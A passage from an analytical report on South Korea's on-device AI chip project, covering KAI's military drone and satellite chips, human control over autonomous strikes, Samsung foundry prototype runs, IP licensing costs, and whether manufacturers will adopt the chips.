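Chips for military use traditionally have to work from −55 to 125 °C. The lower limit is 15 degrees colder than that of the toughest car grade described earlier. The chips also have to survive vibration and sudden acceleration. At ten times the force of gravity, a 50-gram computing module loads its mountings as if it weighed half a kilogram, and repeated shaking can crack the solder that holds a chip to its board. An expendable drone may spend ten years in a warehouse, through hot summers and cold winters, and then has to work the first time it is used.

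Radiation matters more in orbit than in the air. If a cosmic particle flipped a bit in the chip's memory once every 100,000 hours at sea level, this would happen about once every 330 hours at the altitude of an airliner, where such particles are roughly 300 times as common. A one-hour flight would then have a 0.3 percent chance of an error, and error-correcting memory would fix most such errors.

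Over five years in orbit, or about 44,000 hours, a satellite would have more than 130 errors even at the airliner's rate, and radiation in orbit is harsher. Radiation also gradually wears out transistors, and a single particle can destroy the chip by causing a short circuit. KAI may therefore need a tougher version for satellites, perhaps using the project's IP block for extreme environments. Some evidence from orbit may come sooner, because Mobilint's REGULUS chip is due to run AI calculations on the satellite launched in October, according to 이데일리's *국산 AI 반도체, 누리호 타고 우주로…모빌린트 NPU 첫 탑재* (2026).

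The strongest argument for a Korean chip is security of supply. In 2023 the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys South Korea's weapons, examined 6,945 chips in 54 major weapon systems. Foreign companies had designed and made 98.9 percent of them, according to 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] K방산의 ‘숨은 약점’ 국방반도체…외산 의존도 99% 벗어날까*.

Weapons often stay in service for 20 to 30 years, much longer than most chips stay on sale. If a supplier discontinues a chip or the supplier's government blocks exports, the weapon's maker has to test a replacement, which can delay production and repairs. American export controls can also apply when South Korea exports a weapon that contains an American chip.

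A chip designed in South Korea and made by Samsung would reduce these risks but not remove them all. It may still contain processor designs licensed from Arm, and American rules can cover chips made abroad with American technology. Samsung may also retire the manufacturing process before the drone leaves service, so KAI could stockpile chips. If each wafer produced 500 working chips, ten wafers would be enough for 5,000 drones.

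권 reports that weapon makers want chips already proven reliable in real systems, so they buy foreign ones, and Korean designers never get the chance to build a record. A successful flight in KAI's drone would give Supergate its first evidence of reliability. But KAI sells its aircraft to armed forces, so its approval alone isn't enough to create a market.

The government is trying to create one. A law on defence semiconductors is due to take effect in December 2026, and the procurement agency plans to choose 100 priority chip technologies by the end of the year. The government's 2027 budget bill would raise defence spending by 8.2 percent to 73.3 trillion won.

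Drone makers don't have to wait for KAI's chip, however. In Seoul in September 2026, the American company SiMa.ai demonstrated a production-ready AI board for drones (전, 2026, *"음성으로 타깃 추적"…시마AI, 차세대 드론용 AI 보드 'D137' 공개*). ZDNet Korea reported in October that the Korean company Daon I&C had shown swarming drones that already use a Korean AI chip. KAI's chip will need an advantage over such products in performance, price or resistance to harsh conditions.

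### Kailot and the reconnaissance satellites

KAI plans to use the chip next in KAiLOT, the AI pilot it is developing for drones, fighters and helicopters. An AI pilot processes an aircraft's sensor data in real time to control the flight and the mission. KAI wants unmanned aircraft to fly ahead of its KF-21 fighter, scout dangerous areas and protect the fighter.

Sungshin Lim, KAI's head of AI development, said in August 2026 that flight demonstrations had brought Kailot to level 4 or 5 on a US Air Force Research Laboratory autonomy scale that runs from 0 to 10 (full autonomy). At level 4, an aircraft can adapt to faults and unexpected events in flight, and at level 5, several aircraft can coordinate in real time. The Asia Business Daily's *(14) Sungshin Lim, Head of AI Development at Korea Aerospace Industries* also reports Lim's view that KAI is still well behind the world's leading companies.

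The flight demonstrations also show that Kailot can already run on other hardware, so KAI doesn't need the new chip to continue developing its AI pilot. Moving Kailot to the chip will take the same kind of conversion and retesting as moving Hyundai's Atria software would.

Training data is another difficulty. KAI has more than 37,000 hours of flight tests, but these contain little that would teach an AI pilot to recognise enemy weapons, so Lim's team generates artificial data in simulated environments. In March 2025, KAI bought a 9.87 percent stake in GenGenAI, a Seoul company that specialises in generating such data (Kadidal, *KAI collaborates with companies to develop AI pilot for UAVs*). In July 2026, it also agreed to develop a defence AI model with Naver (최, 2026, *네이버·KAI, 방산 AI 파운데이션 모델 개발 협력...독자 기술로 '소버린' 구현*).

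Lim fears that South Korea may one day need foreign approval to use the "brains" of its own weapons. KAI has signed a contract for autonomous flight software from the American company Shield AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAI Validates Autonomous Flight with US Unmanned Combat Aircraft*. Replacing the chip alone would not end KAI's dependence on foreign software.

KAI's satellite plan is less advanced. It wants reconnaissance satellites to analyse pictures in orbit before they send anything to the ground, because they can take pictures faster than they can transmit them. As a rough example, a camera that photographs a strip 12 kilometres wide in half-metre pixels, from a satellite that covers 7 kilometres of ground a second, produces about 336 million pixels a second, or 4 gigabits per second at 12 bits per pixel. If the satellite can transmit 0.8 gigabits per second, it can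 send only about two minutes of pictures during a ten-minute pass over a ground station.

A chip on the satellite could discard cloudy pictures and send those of vehicles or ships first. It could also send just a list of what it found and where, which would take seconds. But if the chip missed a target and the satellite deleted the picture, no analyst on the ground could find the mistake.

In the long term, KAI aims to connect aircraft, drones, satellites and ground systems through Korean chips and networks. *KAI, 드론에 AI 두뇌 심는다…투자기업 6곳 기술 결집* (류, 2026) reports that in September 2026 KAI met companies it has invested in to discuss direct communication between drones and AI that works on site. Direct links could let nearby drones share what they see after losing contact with their operators.

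### Human control over the use of force

The project's drones are meant to be able to strike without a communications link. In such a strike, no one can approve the attack at the last moment or call it off. People can control the attack only before launch, by choosing the target, the area where the drone may attack and the time when it must stop.

These limits can be tight or loose. An operator might send a drone to hit a radar at known coordinates, with the camera used only to steer for the last kilometre, or to search 100 square kilometres for anything that looks like a tank. The same chip could do both jobs, so its specifications don't determine how much control people will keep. A drone could also be programmed to return whenever it lost contact, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer.

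In the scenario that The Asia Business Daily describes for KAI's drones, the KF-21's pilot decides where to go, what to prioritise and when to abort the mission, but the scenario doesn't cover who approves an individual shot. It also depends on a working link between the drones and the fighter. 류's account of the chip project doesn't mention human approval either.

Other Korean drones can already identify targets automatically. ETNews reported that Korean Air flew 22 drones in a demonstration for the defence ministry on 16 September 2026, and that two of them used AI to find targets for a simultaneous strike. *South Korea Develops Domestic AI Semiconductors for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026), an OECD entry in a database of AI risks, classes KAI's project as a hazard because autonomous weapons could plausibly cause harm. An AI system wrote that assessment, and it isn't the OECD's official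 view.

South Korea has favoured limits based on the existing laws of war over a general ban on autonomous weapons. At United Nations talks in 2023, it joined the United States, Britain, Japan and three other countries in proposing to ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack civilians or whose effects can't be limited as the laws of war require. The proposal would not require a person to approve every attack.

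In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on military AI and, along with about 60 other countries, endorsed its Blueprint for Action. The blueprint supports "appropriate human involvement", including human judgement and control over the use of force, but it isn't legally binding. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used only for defence or national security, so its safety duties won't apply to a purely military drone.

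## How the designs get manufactured

Samsung Foundry will manufacture the car chip, the drone chip and reportedly two of the appliance chips. In November 2026 it offered to give Korean on-device chips priority for prototypes in 2027, on processes from 28 to 2 nanometres. The project needs this help because a design usually goes through two or more prototype runs before it is ready for sale, and each run on an advanced process can cost billions of won.

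### From layout to working chip

A factory builds a chip in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. An advanced chip can need 60 masks or more. The design house checks the finished layout against the foundry's rules and hands over the files, a step called tape-out. After that, any change to the circuits requires new masks.

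A foundry typically needs a day to a day and a half per masked layer, so 60 layers take two to three months. Technicians then test every chip on the wafer with fine probes, cut the wafer up and seal the working chips in packages. The designers can run their software on the real chip at full speed only after the chips are packaged. Before tape-out they rely on simulations, which can take hours to reproduce one second of operation.

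The first version of a complex chip often contains errors, some of which software can work around. Fixing an error in the wiring may require new masks only for the upper layers, and foundries often keep a few half-finished wafers for this purpose. An error in the arrangement of the transistors usually requires a full set of new masks.

Suppose it takes four months to get from tape-out to packaged chips, four months to test them and three months to correct the design. With a second round of manufacturing and testing, the total is:

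4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 19 months

A consortium on this schedule would need its first tape-out by the end of May 2029 to have a tested chip by the end of 2030. If it needed a third version, the first tape-out would have to be by June 2028. The ministry's 2025 plan, which scheduled prototypes for 2028, left time for a third version.

### What sharing a wafer saves

The lithography machine exposes the wafer in about 60 identical rectangles, one at a time, each measuring at most 26 by 33 millimetres. An 8 by 8 millimetre chip fills less than 8 percent of a full-size rectangle. In a multi-project wafer (MPW) run, the foundry fills the rest with other companies' designs, and all of them share one set of masks. Each company gets about 60 copies of its chip per wafer, enough for basic testing. In a dedicated run, one company pays for all the masks and wafers.

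Foundries negotiate prices privately, so the table uses round numbers, roughly in line with industry estimates, to show how the cost grows. It assumes a batch of 25 wafers and ten companies with equal shares, and leaves out the foundry's extra charges for organising an MPW run.

| Process | Mask set, billion won | 25 wafers, billion won | Dedicated run, billion won | One-tenth share, billion won |
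|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 14 nm | 5 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 nm | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 nm | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 nm | 40 | 0.75 | 40.8 | 4.1 |

Masks make up at least 95 percent of the cost in every row, so nearly all of the saving comes from sharing them. A dedicated run at 2 nanometres costs 19 times as much as one at 28 and would use 43 percent of the estimated 94 billion won for an average item outside the appliance group.

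Equipment is one reason for the jump below 8 nanometres. The 5-, 4- and 2-nanometre processes need extreme ultraviolet machines for their most important layers. *삼성 파운드리, DUV 쓰는 8나노 공정 '8LPU' 2세대 내놓는다* (이, 2026) explains that these machines cost hundreds of billions of won each and that only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Samsung's 8-nanometre process uses older machines, whose cost the company has partly written off, and is already certified for car and industrial chips. A new version, due by the end of 2026, should use 15 percent less power than the last one. Samsung is aiming it at chips for cars, robots and other devices, so it could suit the project's robot chips well.

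The masks for an MPW run also carry other companies' designs, so they can't be used for mass production, and a company whose prototype works still has to buy its own. At 5 nanometres, it would spend 2.1 billion won on the MPW run and then 20.5 billion on a dedicated run. Starting with the dedicated run would save the 2.1 billion, but a serious error would cost another 20.5 billion. The MPW run is therefore worth paying for if the chance of such an error is above about 10 percent, as it almost certainly is for a start-up's first chip on a new process.

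Hyundai's chip will need dedicated runs in any case, because a single shared run can't supply the three production batches that AEC-Q100 testing requires.

### Samsung's 21 prototype runs

The November undertaking covers 21 runs in 2027, both MPW and dedicated: three at 2 nm, four at 4 nm, three at 5 nm, three at 8 nm, three at 14 nm and five at 28 nm. 박's article gives these figures in the text but lists 18 runs in a subheading. 장, who also reported the ministry's announcement, gives the total as 21.

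The figure of 18 probably comes from a calendar that Samsung presented in June. *삼성전자 파운드리, 국산 AI칩 지원사격…내년 2나노 MPW 확대* (권, 2026) reports that the company planned 18 MPW runs for 2027, in the first such calendar to include the 2-nanometre process, and said it might add more.

| Process | June calendar | November undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 nm | 7 | 7 |
| 5 to 28 nm | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 18 | 21 |

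The close match suggests that Samsung added three runs on the less advanced processes to its existing calendar. In November, therefore, Korean designers gained mostly a better place in the queue.

The designers have no guarantee of that place, however. 장 reports that Samsung plans to find out in advance what prototypes they need and to give them priority when it allocates its lines, in coordination with existing production schedules. Neither 장 nor 박 mentions a contract, a reserved number of wafers or a penalty for delay.

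Samsung will also have little spare capacity. Kang Seok-chae, a Samsung Foundry executive, said in October that 2027 demand would greatly exceed capacity on all processes of 8 nanometres and below (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). Thirteen of the 21 runs are on those processes. Samsung is adding capacity at 8, 4 and 2 nanometres, but Kang didn't mention 5 nanometres, the process for Hyundai's chip.

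Even so, Samsung will probably keep its promise on prototypes, because they need very little factory capacity. At 25 wafers each, the 13 runs need 325 wafers, while a large chip factory processes tens of thousands a month. Korean foundries have also made prototypes for start-ups before, through a council of foundries and fabless companies that the Ministry of SMEs and Startups set up in 2022. The council has organised three rounds of MPW prototypes for promising start-ups, according to Venture Square's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups Holds 7th ‘Fabless-Foundry Symbiotic Council’*. Mass production needs far more wafers, and Samsung has not announced a similar priority for it.

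The runs almost certainly serve Korean chip designers in general. 장 says Korean on-device prototypes get priority, without limiting this to the project. Twenty-one runs would be far too many for eight chips and two IP blocks, most of which won't have a finished layout by then. Even a run in December 2027 would come less than 16 months after the consortia became final.

The appliance chip that the ministry wants early is the most likely to be ready. Other designers could use the runs for small test chips, such as a single section of an NPU. In September a Samsung Foundry manager listed development speed among the three things fabless customers care about most. The headline of 전 (2026), *"개발기간 9개월로 단축"… 삼성 파운드리, 2나노·DTCO로 AI칩 승부수*, mentions a development time of nine months. That probably covers only part of the work, such as the layout, but if it covered a whole chip, several of the project's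 designs could be ready for the 2027 runs.

The project will need most of its prototype runs in 2028 and 2029, and Samsung's undertaking covers neither year.

### The June task force

The ministry launched a manufacturing support task force in June 2026 to help with semiconductor IP, foundry access and the cost of design software. Herald Business reports that eleven organisations signed its founding memorandum, and names five of them. Asia Business Daily lists another four companies as members, and they probably signed too.

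| Organisation | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Industry ministry | Policy and state funding |
| Korea Evaluation Institute of Industrial Technology | Management of state research projects |
| Samsung Electronics | Manufacturing |
| Arm, UK | Processor designs |
| Synopsys, US | Design software and semiconductor IP |
| Cadence, US | Design software and semiconductor IP |
| OpenEdge Technology, South Korea | IP for connecting memory |
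| Qualitas Semiconductor, South Korea | IP for high-speed connections |
| Chips&Media, South Korea | IP for processing video |

Neither outlet names the other two. The Korea Semiconductor Industry Association attended the event and is a plausible candidate.

The help seems to have changed form since June, when both outlets reported that the task force would cover or subsidise IP and software costs. The IP help announced in November consisted of flexible payment terms and shared packages from the IP companies. A subsidy makes a licence cheaper for the chip designer, whereas flexible terms may only postpone the bill. The ministry may still pay for licences out of the project's budget, but none of these reports gives an amount.

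### How semiconductor IP is priced

A chip designer usually pays for semiconductor IP in two ways. It pays a licence fee to use the circuit in a design, most of it long before it sells any chips. It may then owe a royalty on every chip it sells, either a fixed sum or a percentage of the price.

In September 2026, for example, CoAsia SEMI, the design house in LG's appliance task, agreed to pay Qualitas a licence fee of about 2 billion won for a MIPI block, which connects a chip to cameras and displays (전 (2026), in *퀄리타스반도체, 코아시아세미와 20억 규모 'MIPI 서브시스템' IP 라이선스 계약*). The fee is nearly four times Mobilint's total sales in 2024.

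An SoC needs many IP blocks. According to Design & Reuse, the robot chip that Semifive is developing for Mobilint will need blocks for memory, chiplet connections and PCIe Gen6, a fast link to other chips. In November, 전 (2026) reported in *퀄리타스반도체, 모빌린트에 초고속 IP 통합 솔루션 공급…NPU 기반 AI SoC 협력* that Qualitas will supply several IP blocks, including a chiplet connection, for a Mobilint SoC. That SoC may well be the robot chip.

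If a chip uses ten licensed blocks at 2 billion won each, the licences cost 20 billion won. Spread over five years, that adds 4,000 won per chip if LG puts it in a million appliances a year, but 800,000 won if a robot maker uses 5,000 a year. A 2 percent royalty on a chip that sells for 20,000 won would be 400 won. Small companies therefore have much more trouble with the licence fee than with the royalty. Herald Business describes IP licences as the largest part of development costs, though at 2 nanometres a dedicated set of masks could well cost more.

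Flexible payment would reduce the cash the designer needs up front. If, for example, the designer pays 30 percent at signing and the rest when mass production starts, it needs 6 billion won at first instead of 20 billion. It can raise the other 14 billion from investors once it has a working chip to show them. If the chip never reaches production, whether the designer still owes the 14 billion depends on the contract.

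An IP company could also share the risk by replacing the later payment with a higher royalty. That could work for a washing machine chip, where 14 billion won spread over five million units is 2,800 won each. Spread over 25,000 robots, it would be 560,000 won each, and few IP companies would take the risk on a robot that expensive to equip. Flexible terms are therefore likely to help least with low-volume chips, for which licences add the most to the cost of each unit.

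Shared packages could lower the total, since one negotiation would cover blocks that several designers need, but they work better for some kinds of IP than for others. Many processor designs come as a description of logic, which a design house can lay out for any process. The circuits that send signals in and out of a chip depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors, so engineers have to redraw them for each process. A memory connection for Samsung's 5-nanometre process can't be used in a 14-nanometre design. If the eight chips end up on five or six different processes, they won't share much of this physical IP, and the ministry could save more by getting consortia to use the same processes than through shared packages.

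### The project's own two IP blocks

Neither 장 nor 박 gives a specification, a developer or a budget for the roadmap's two IP blocks.

A physical interface for memory or chiplets would be a sensible choice for the leading-edge block. Designers have to license these circuits again for every process, and a Korean version would make them less dependent on Synopsys and Cadence. It would also earn more royalties than a specialised block, because many companies need it.

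The block for extreme environments presumably has to withstand heat, cold, vibration or radiation. One common protection against radiation is to build three copies of a circuit and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error during a flight, the chance that two or more fail is about:

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million

The protected circuit takes up more than three times the area of an unprotected one and uses roughly three times the power. That may be acceptable for the part of a drone chip that controls flight, but hardly for the chip's whole NPU.

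Chip designers want to see measurements from real silicon, made on the process they intend to use, before they license a block. Both blocks will therefore need test chips, which are small enough to share a manufacturing run. The blocks and the chips have the same deadline, so a chip that goes to tape-out in 2028 or 2029 can't safely depend on a block that engineers are still testing. The next generation of chips will probably be the first to benefit.

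### Samsung's interest and the risk of one foundry

Samsung is a distant second to TSMC in the foundry market. TSMC had 73 percent of the market in the first quarter and Samsung had 7 percent, according to an iNews24 headline. Samsung has about three times as many foundry customers as in 2017 and expects to have four times the 2017 number by 2029, according to *삼성전자 "2029년 파운드리 고객사 4배·HPC 매출 비중 66%로 확대"* (황, 2026). Korean start-ups can help it reach that number, and a company that makes its prototypes at Samsung usually stays there for mass production.

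The project's chips will bring foundries little money. If LG bought five million entry-level appliance chips a year and each 28-nanometre wafer yielded 2,500 of them, LG's supplier would need 2,000 wafers a year, worth 8 billion won at the price used in the cost table. By comparison, Samsung signed a memorandum with the American chip company Broadcom in July 2026 on cooperation worth $200 billion, or about 292 trillion won, which includes memory and packaging as well as foundry work (권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 292조원 규모 반도체 파운드리·메모리 협력*).

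Samsung wants high-performance computing, mainly chips for data centres, to grow from 28 percent of its foundry revenue to 66 percent by 2029, the year before the project's chips are due. *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의* (권 and 황, 2026) cites a broker's forecast that the foundry business will return to profit in the fourth quarter of 2027. The same broker expects AMD to start using Samsung's 2-nanometre process in 2028, but AMD hasn't confirmed this. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung too, because TSMC can't meet demand at 2 nanometres. If these companies sign up, a small Korean designer will have to compete with them for production lines when its chip is ready.

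Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, identifies yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, as the main doubt about Samsung. Yield depends on the size of the chip as well as on the factory. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, it is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61 percent of chips of one square centimetre work, but only 2 percent of chips of eight square centimetres, the size of a large data centre processor. Poor yields would therefore hurt the project much less than they would hurt Amazon or Google, but they would still raise the cost of each working chip. If a 5-nanometre wafer costs 20 million won and holds 600 chips of one square centimetre, each working chip costs about 55,000 won at 0.5 defects per square centimetre and 37,000 won at 0.1.

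A designer who is unhappy with Samsung can't easily switch foundries. Samsung is the only Korean foundry that offers processes of 28 nanometres and below to outside customers, so the designer would have to use a foreign company, most likely TSMC. For a 5-nanometre chip, the move would cost another 20.5 billion won for masks and wafers. If half of the ten licensed blocks were physical IP, new versions of those would cost up to 10 billion won more. The total of about 30 billion won is almost a third of an average item's budget, and it excludes engineers' pay for redoing the layout and tests.

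A consortium could lower that risk by choosing IP available for both foundries and keeping as much of its design as possible independent of the manufacturing process. LG, which has long used TSMC, and Supergate, which is designing another chip for TSMC's process, already have experience with both foundries. Most of the smaller designers will probably depend on Samsung, because preparing for two foundries would take engineers away from a chip whose schedule is already tight.

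## Earlier Korean AI chip programmes and whether manufacturers will adopt these chips

South Korea has funded AI chip research since 2020, and several Korean designers now have working chips and paying customers. However, their best-known customers use the chips in data centres, not in cars or appliances. In the on-device project, manufacturers lead the development, which is meant to secure customers, but neither 장 nor 박 mentions any obligation to buy the finished chips.

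### State research since 2020

In 2020 the science and industry ministries began a ten-year AI chip programme with a planned budget of about 1 trillion won. It covered NPUs and processing-in-memory (PIM), in which the memory chip does some of the arithmetic, so it sends less data to the processor. By June 2026 the government had invested more than 470 billion won in research on such chips, according to *IITP recognizes domestic AI chip ecosystem growth as Korea's top R&D achievement* (Nam, 2026).

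IITP, the agency that manages research for the science ministry, called the growth of Korea's AI chip companies the country's top research achievement in information technology. It was judging its own ministry's spending, so it had a reason to be generous. Part of its case is that investors have put more than 800 billion won into FuriosaAI and 640 billion into Rebellions, which both design data centre chips. That is three times the state's 470 billion in total, but the investment reflects expected sales more than actual ones.

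Both companies have produced more than one generation of chips. FuriosaAI followed Warboy, a chip for image recognition, with Renegade, which can run language models. In 2025 FuriosaAI turned down a reported $800 million takeover offer from Meta. Rebellions followed ATOM with REBEL-Quad, and in 2024 it merged with Sapeon, the chip affiliate of the mobile operator SK Telecom.

SK Telecom now runs AI services on Rebellions' ATOM-Max chips, with capacity for 50 million requests a day. Samsung SDS rents out computing power on FuriosaAI's Renegade chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic AI Semiconductors Enter Full-Scale Mass Production and Commercialization*. The Samsung SDS service is probably the better test of demand, because SK Telecom got a stake in Rebellions through the merger and benefits if Rebellions succeeds.

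Export contracts for Korean AI chips had passed $30 million by June 2026, about a tenth of what the state had spent on research over six years. This is a small return so far, though the figure excludes sales within South Korea, and chips often sell for years after their development ends.

Success in data centres is also weak evidence of success in cars and appliances. A data centre operator can install a few hundred Korean chips next to its Nvidia processors and move the work back if the Korean chips disappoint. A carmaker has to choose a chip years before a car goes on sale and then support it for as long as customers drive the car.

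### Why K-Cloud lost more than half its budget

The science ministry's K-Cloud project aims to build data centres with Korean AI chips. The ministry wanted these centres to use a tenth of the energy of data centres with graphics processors and to train AI models at least twice as efficiently. It also wanted Korean technology to have a share of more than 20 percent in the country's data centres.

The preliminary feasibility study, completed the year before the project started, cut the budget by 57 percent. The research evaluation institute KISTEP found no plan for obtaining chips that could train models, and little evidence that Rebellions' Rebel or FuriosaAI's Renegade could train them. Samsung and SK hynix were still testing their PIM chips. KISTEP also found that 63 companies had sent letters of intent to take part, but it found no confirmation of how much they would invest, according to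 Asia Business Daily.

The table compares K-Cloud's funding with that of the on-device project, in billions of won.

| Source of money | K-Cloud, proposed | K-Cloud, approved | On-device project |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 799.4 | 342.7 | 511.1 |
| Companies | 141.1 | 60.4 | 289.1 |
| Total | 940.5 | 403.1 | 800.2 |
| Companies' share | 15% | 15% | 36% |

The objection about training doesn't apply to the on-device project, because a washing machine or a drone only has to run a finished model. The objection about company money would have been fair in May 2025, when the manufacturers had signed only memorandums of understanding. Companies are now due to pay more than a third of the cost, which is a much firmer commitment. But the project skipped the feasibility study, so KISTEP never examined whether the manufacturers would buy the chips.

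### The science ministry's own trials

In May 2025 the science ministry called for applications to four programmes worth 32.2 billion won. According to the ministry's notice (과학기술정보통신부, 2025), the programmes were meant to replace small technical trials with large demonstrations that create demand for Korean AI chips.

In August 2026, South Korea's government launched 22 more tasks under three programmes, one of them specifically for on-device AI services. Seven of the tasks involve physical AI and should produce working examples by the end of 2027. *과기정통부, 국산 AI 반도체 사업 합동 착수보고회 개최* (최, 2026) describes a system that will detect flooding in Cheonan and warn people on the spot. Earlier trials used Mobilint's chips in robots that look after poultry and FuriosaAI's in a platform for managing wildfires.

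These trials overlap little with the industry ministry's project, because they use existing chips and the seven physical AI tasks should end three years before the new chips are due. They could even help the project, since Mobilint's experience with a robot in a dusty poultry shed should be useful for Daedong's farm machine.

The risk of duplication is greater in chip design. *AI-반도체 이니셔티브* (2024), a joint plan by several ministries, already included on-device processors customised for different industries, according to the summary from PACST, the presidential science advisory council. The science ministry is also paying Supergate, probably the designer of KAI's drone chip, to develop a low-power on-device chip from chiplets. The state may therefore pay twice for similar circuits unless the two ministries agree on what Supergate can reuse. 박 reported that participants at a chip industry forum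 in Busan in July 2026 listed scattered support among the industry's main problems.

### Putting the customers in charge

Under the November roadmap, the manufacturers lead the tasks, set the specifications, lend real products and sites for testing, and pay part of the cost. The main advantage is that they can point out mistakes while fixing them is still cheap. Suppose a robot chip lacks a connection for a third camera. If the manufacturer notices before the layout is finished, the designer may need another licence, costing 2 billion won. If it notices after a dedicated prototype run at 5 nanometres, a new run could cost 20 billion won and take months.

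The test sites matter because a new chip usually has no track record. A Doosan arm that works for 5,000 hours in a real factory would give Mobilint evidence to show other robot makers. Kim Hyung-jun, who heads the organisation running the 2020 chip programme, told the Busan forum about a "valley of verification" between research and mass production, where support often stops just when a chip needs performance tests and a trial in a customer's product.

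Kim Yong-seok, a Gachon University professor who worked at Samsung for 31 years, told 장 and 진 that the project was very well planned. He thinks the chips have a good chance of commercial use because customers and designers work as one team on near-commercial prototypes. He also chairs the project's general committee and the AI chip group of the M.AX Alliance, so his view is not independent.

In another interview that month, Kim Yong-seok said that manufacturers want quick results and aren't good at planning chips three or four years ahead, yet the project relies on them to plan that far ahead. LG is probably the best prepared, with about 500 people in its chip design centre. Hyundai closed its Semiconductor Strategy Office in 2024, and Doosan Robotics and Daedong are much smaller companies. Their specifications may suit the robots they sell now better than those they will sell in 2031.

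The strategy committee, which a vice industry minister co-chairs, will have to help settle conflicts between companies. For example, Hyundai might ask for a faster NPU in 2028 for a new version of its driving software, and LX Semicon might warn that the change would delay the chip by eight months. The committee could broker a compromise, but its reported duties don't include deciding who pays for it.

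### What happens if a task fails or nobody buys

장 and 박 also report no specific penalty for missing a target. South Korea's general law on state research lets a ministry change or stop a task after a special evaluation. The heaviest sanctions under that law, such as repayment and exclusion from later programmes, are mainly for misconduct and similar cases, not honest failures.

That leniency is sensible, because companies that had to repay the state after every failure would promise only easy chips. But it leaves the committee to decide what to do when a chip falls behind. Stopping the task would free money for the others, but the ministry would have to admit that it won't deliver all ten items, so a vice minister may find it easier to give the task another year.

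A task can also meet its goals and still produce a chip that nobody uses. The roadmap's goal for 2030 is to develop and verify the ten items, and neither 장 nor 박 reports a sales target. Companies at the Busan forum wanted the government to judge its programmes by customers, mass production and sales instead of papers and patents.

Paying part of the development cost gives a manufacturer a reason to take part seriously, but it doesn't oblige it to buy. Suppose Hyundai has spent 34 billion won on the car chip by 2030. The chip costs 50,000 won less than a foreign one, but adapting the driving software and repeating the safety tests would cost another 30 billion:

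30 billion ÷ 50,000 = 600,000 cars

Switching makes sense only if Hyundai expects to use the chip in more than 600,000 cars. Hyundai can't recover the 34 billion either way, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Korean research rules generally let companies contribute part of their share in kind, such as staff time or equipment, so the cash involved may be smaller.

The ministry could have asked manufacturers to buy a minimum number of chips if the chips met agreed targets for speed, price and reliability. Manufacturers would probably have resisted, since nobody knows in 2026 what Nvidia will sell in 2030. A purchase requirement tied to state funding could also draw a complaint, because World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on a company using domestic goods instead of imports.

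China has gone further. Kim Yong-seok told 장 that the Chinese government guaranteed an early market by requiring the use of domestic AI chips at the trial stage, and that its policies also let companies fail and try again. South Korea would find such a requirement harder to copy, because Hyundai and LG earn much of their money abroad. If they had to use a worse chip, foreign customers could buy another brand.

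Kim Yong-seok instead wants the owners and chief executives of large manufacturers to be determined to use Korean chips. Kim cites Exynos, the processor Samsung designs for its own phones. But in January 2025 Samsung launched all three of its Galaxy S25 models with Qualcomm processors. Since Samsung's phone business can choose another company's processor over Samsung's own, Hyundai can certainly turn down a chip from LX Semicon and HyperAccel.

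### The industry's doubts and the replies

When the ministry fixed the budget in June 2026, DIGITIMES Asia reported continuing concern in the industry that the chips might not reach commercial products, and TechNews reported similar worries. Minister Kim Jung-kwan promised help beyond research funding to get the chips into finished products. Later that month, according to Asia Business Daily, senior ministry official Kim Seong-yeol pointed to the demand-led model, in which manufacturers drive development based on market needs.

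Shin Dong-joo is chief executive of Mobilint, which designs three of the project's chips. According to 안, he told a parliamentary forum in July that Nvidia and Qualcomm had taken all the business of supplying on-device AI processors to car and robot makers. This contradicts the ministry's view that no supplier dominates on-device AI. Shin proposed a national effort to develop complete SoCs, not just AI accelerators.

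Sung Min-seok of OnePredict, which supplies AI systems for industry, said Korean chips are kept out because they lack a track record. Suppliers like OnePredict have no proven Korean hardware design to offer factories, so they have to deliver their AI software with foreign processors and servers. Each sale then adds to the foreign hardware's track record. Park Hyun-gyu, a director at Rebellions, warned that customers are very hard to win back once they settle on one system.

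Kim Byung-soo, who heads chip platform research at the state-backed Korea Electronics Technology Institute, was more hopeful. Kim agreed with the ministry that no standard on-device chip has emerged yet, which gives Korean designers an opening. But Kim said that designing one good chip isn't enough to win over a manufacturer, 황 reports. The designer has to fit it to a specific need, optimise the software, prove it in trials and continue to mass production. Kim's argument answers the doubts about adoption only if the project manages all of these steps.

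The ministry agrees that the project should be judged by whether manufacturers adopt the chips. In November Lee Min-woo, who heads its industrial growth office, said that real cooperation has to be proved by products that use the jointly developed technology, not by promises. The strongest evidence of adoption would be a purchase agreement or a named product with a launch date, but 장 and 박 report neither.

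Companies at the Busan forum wanted public bodies to become the first buyers. Park Yun-kyu, head of the state IT promotion agency NIPA, said at the parliamentary forum that the AI Basic Act already lets public bodies buy innovative products through a special procedure, but that many of them don't know about it. DeepX's chief executive, Kim Nok-won, wants public bodies to be able to evaluate a chip fully before they buy it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Nokwon, CEO of DeepX*. Public orders could help the drone chip most, because the armed forces are its natural customer. They would help the car chip much less, because public bodies buy only a small share of Hyundai's cars.

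### How many chips would pay for the development

The following example is only an illustration. Suppose a chip costs 80 billion won to develop, the project's average per item, and the designer earns 20,000 won on each chip after paying for its manufacture:

80 billion ÷ 20,000 = 4 million chips

The table shows how long each product would take to use 4 million chips, at one chip per unit. The first row uses Hyundai and Kia's approximate total sales, and the third uses the number of DQ-C chips that LG fitted in 2025. The other volumes are assumptions.

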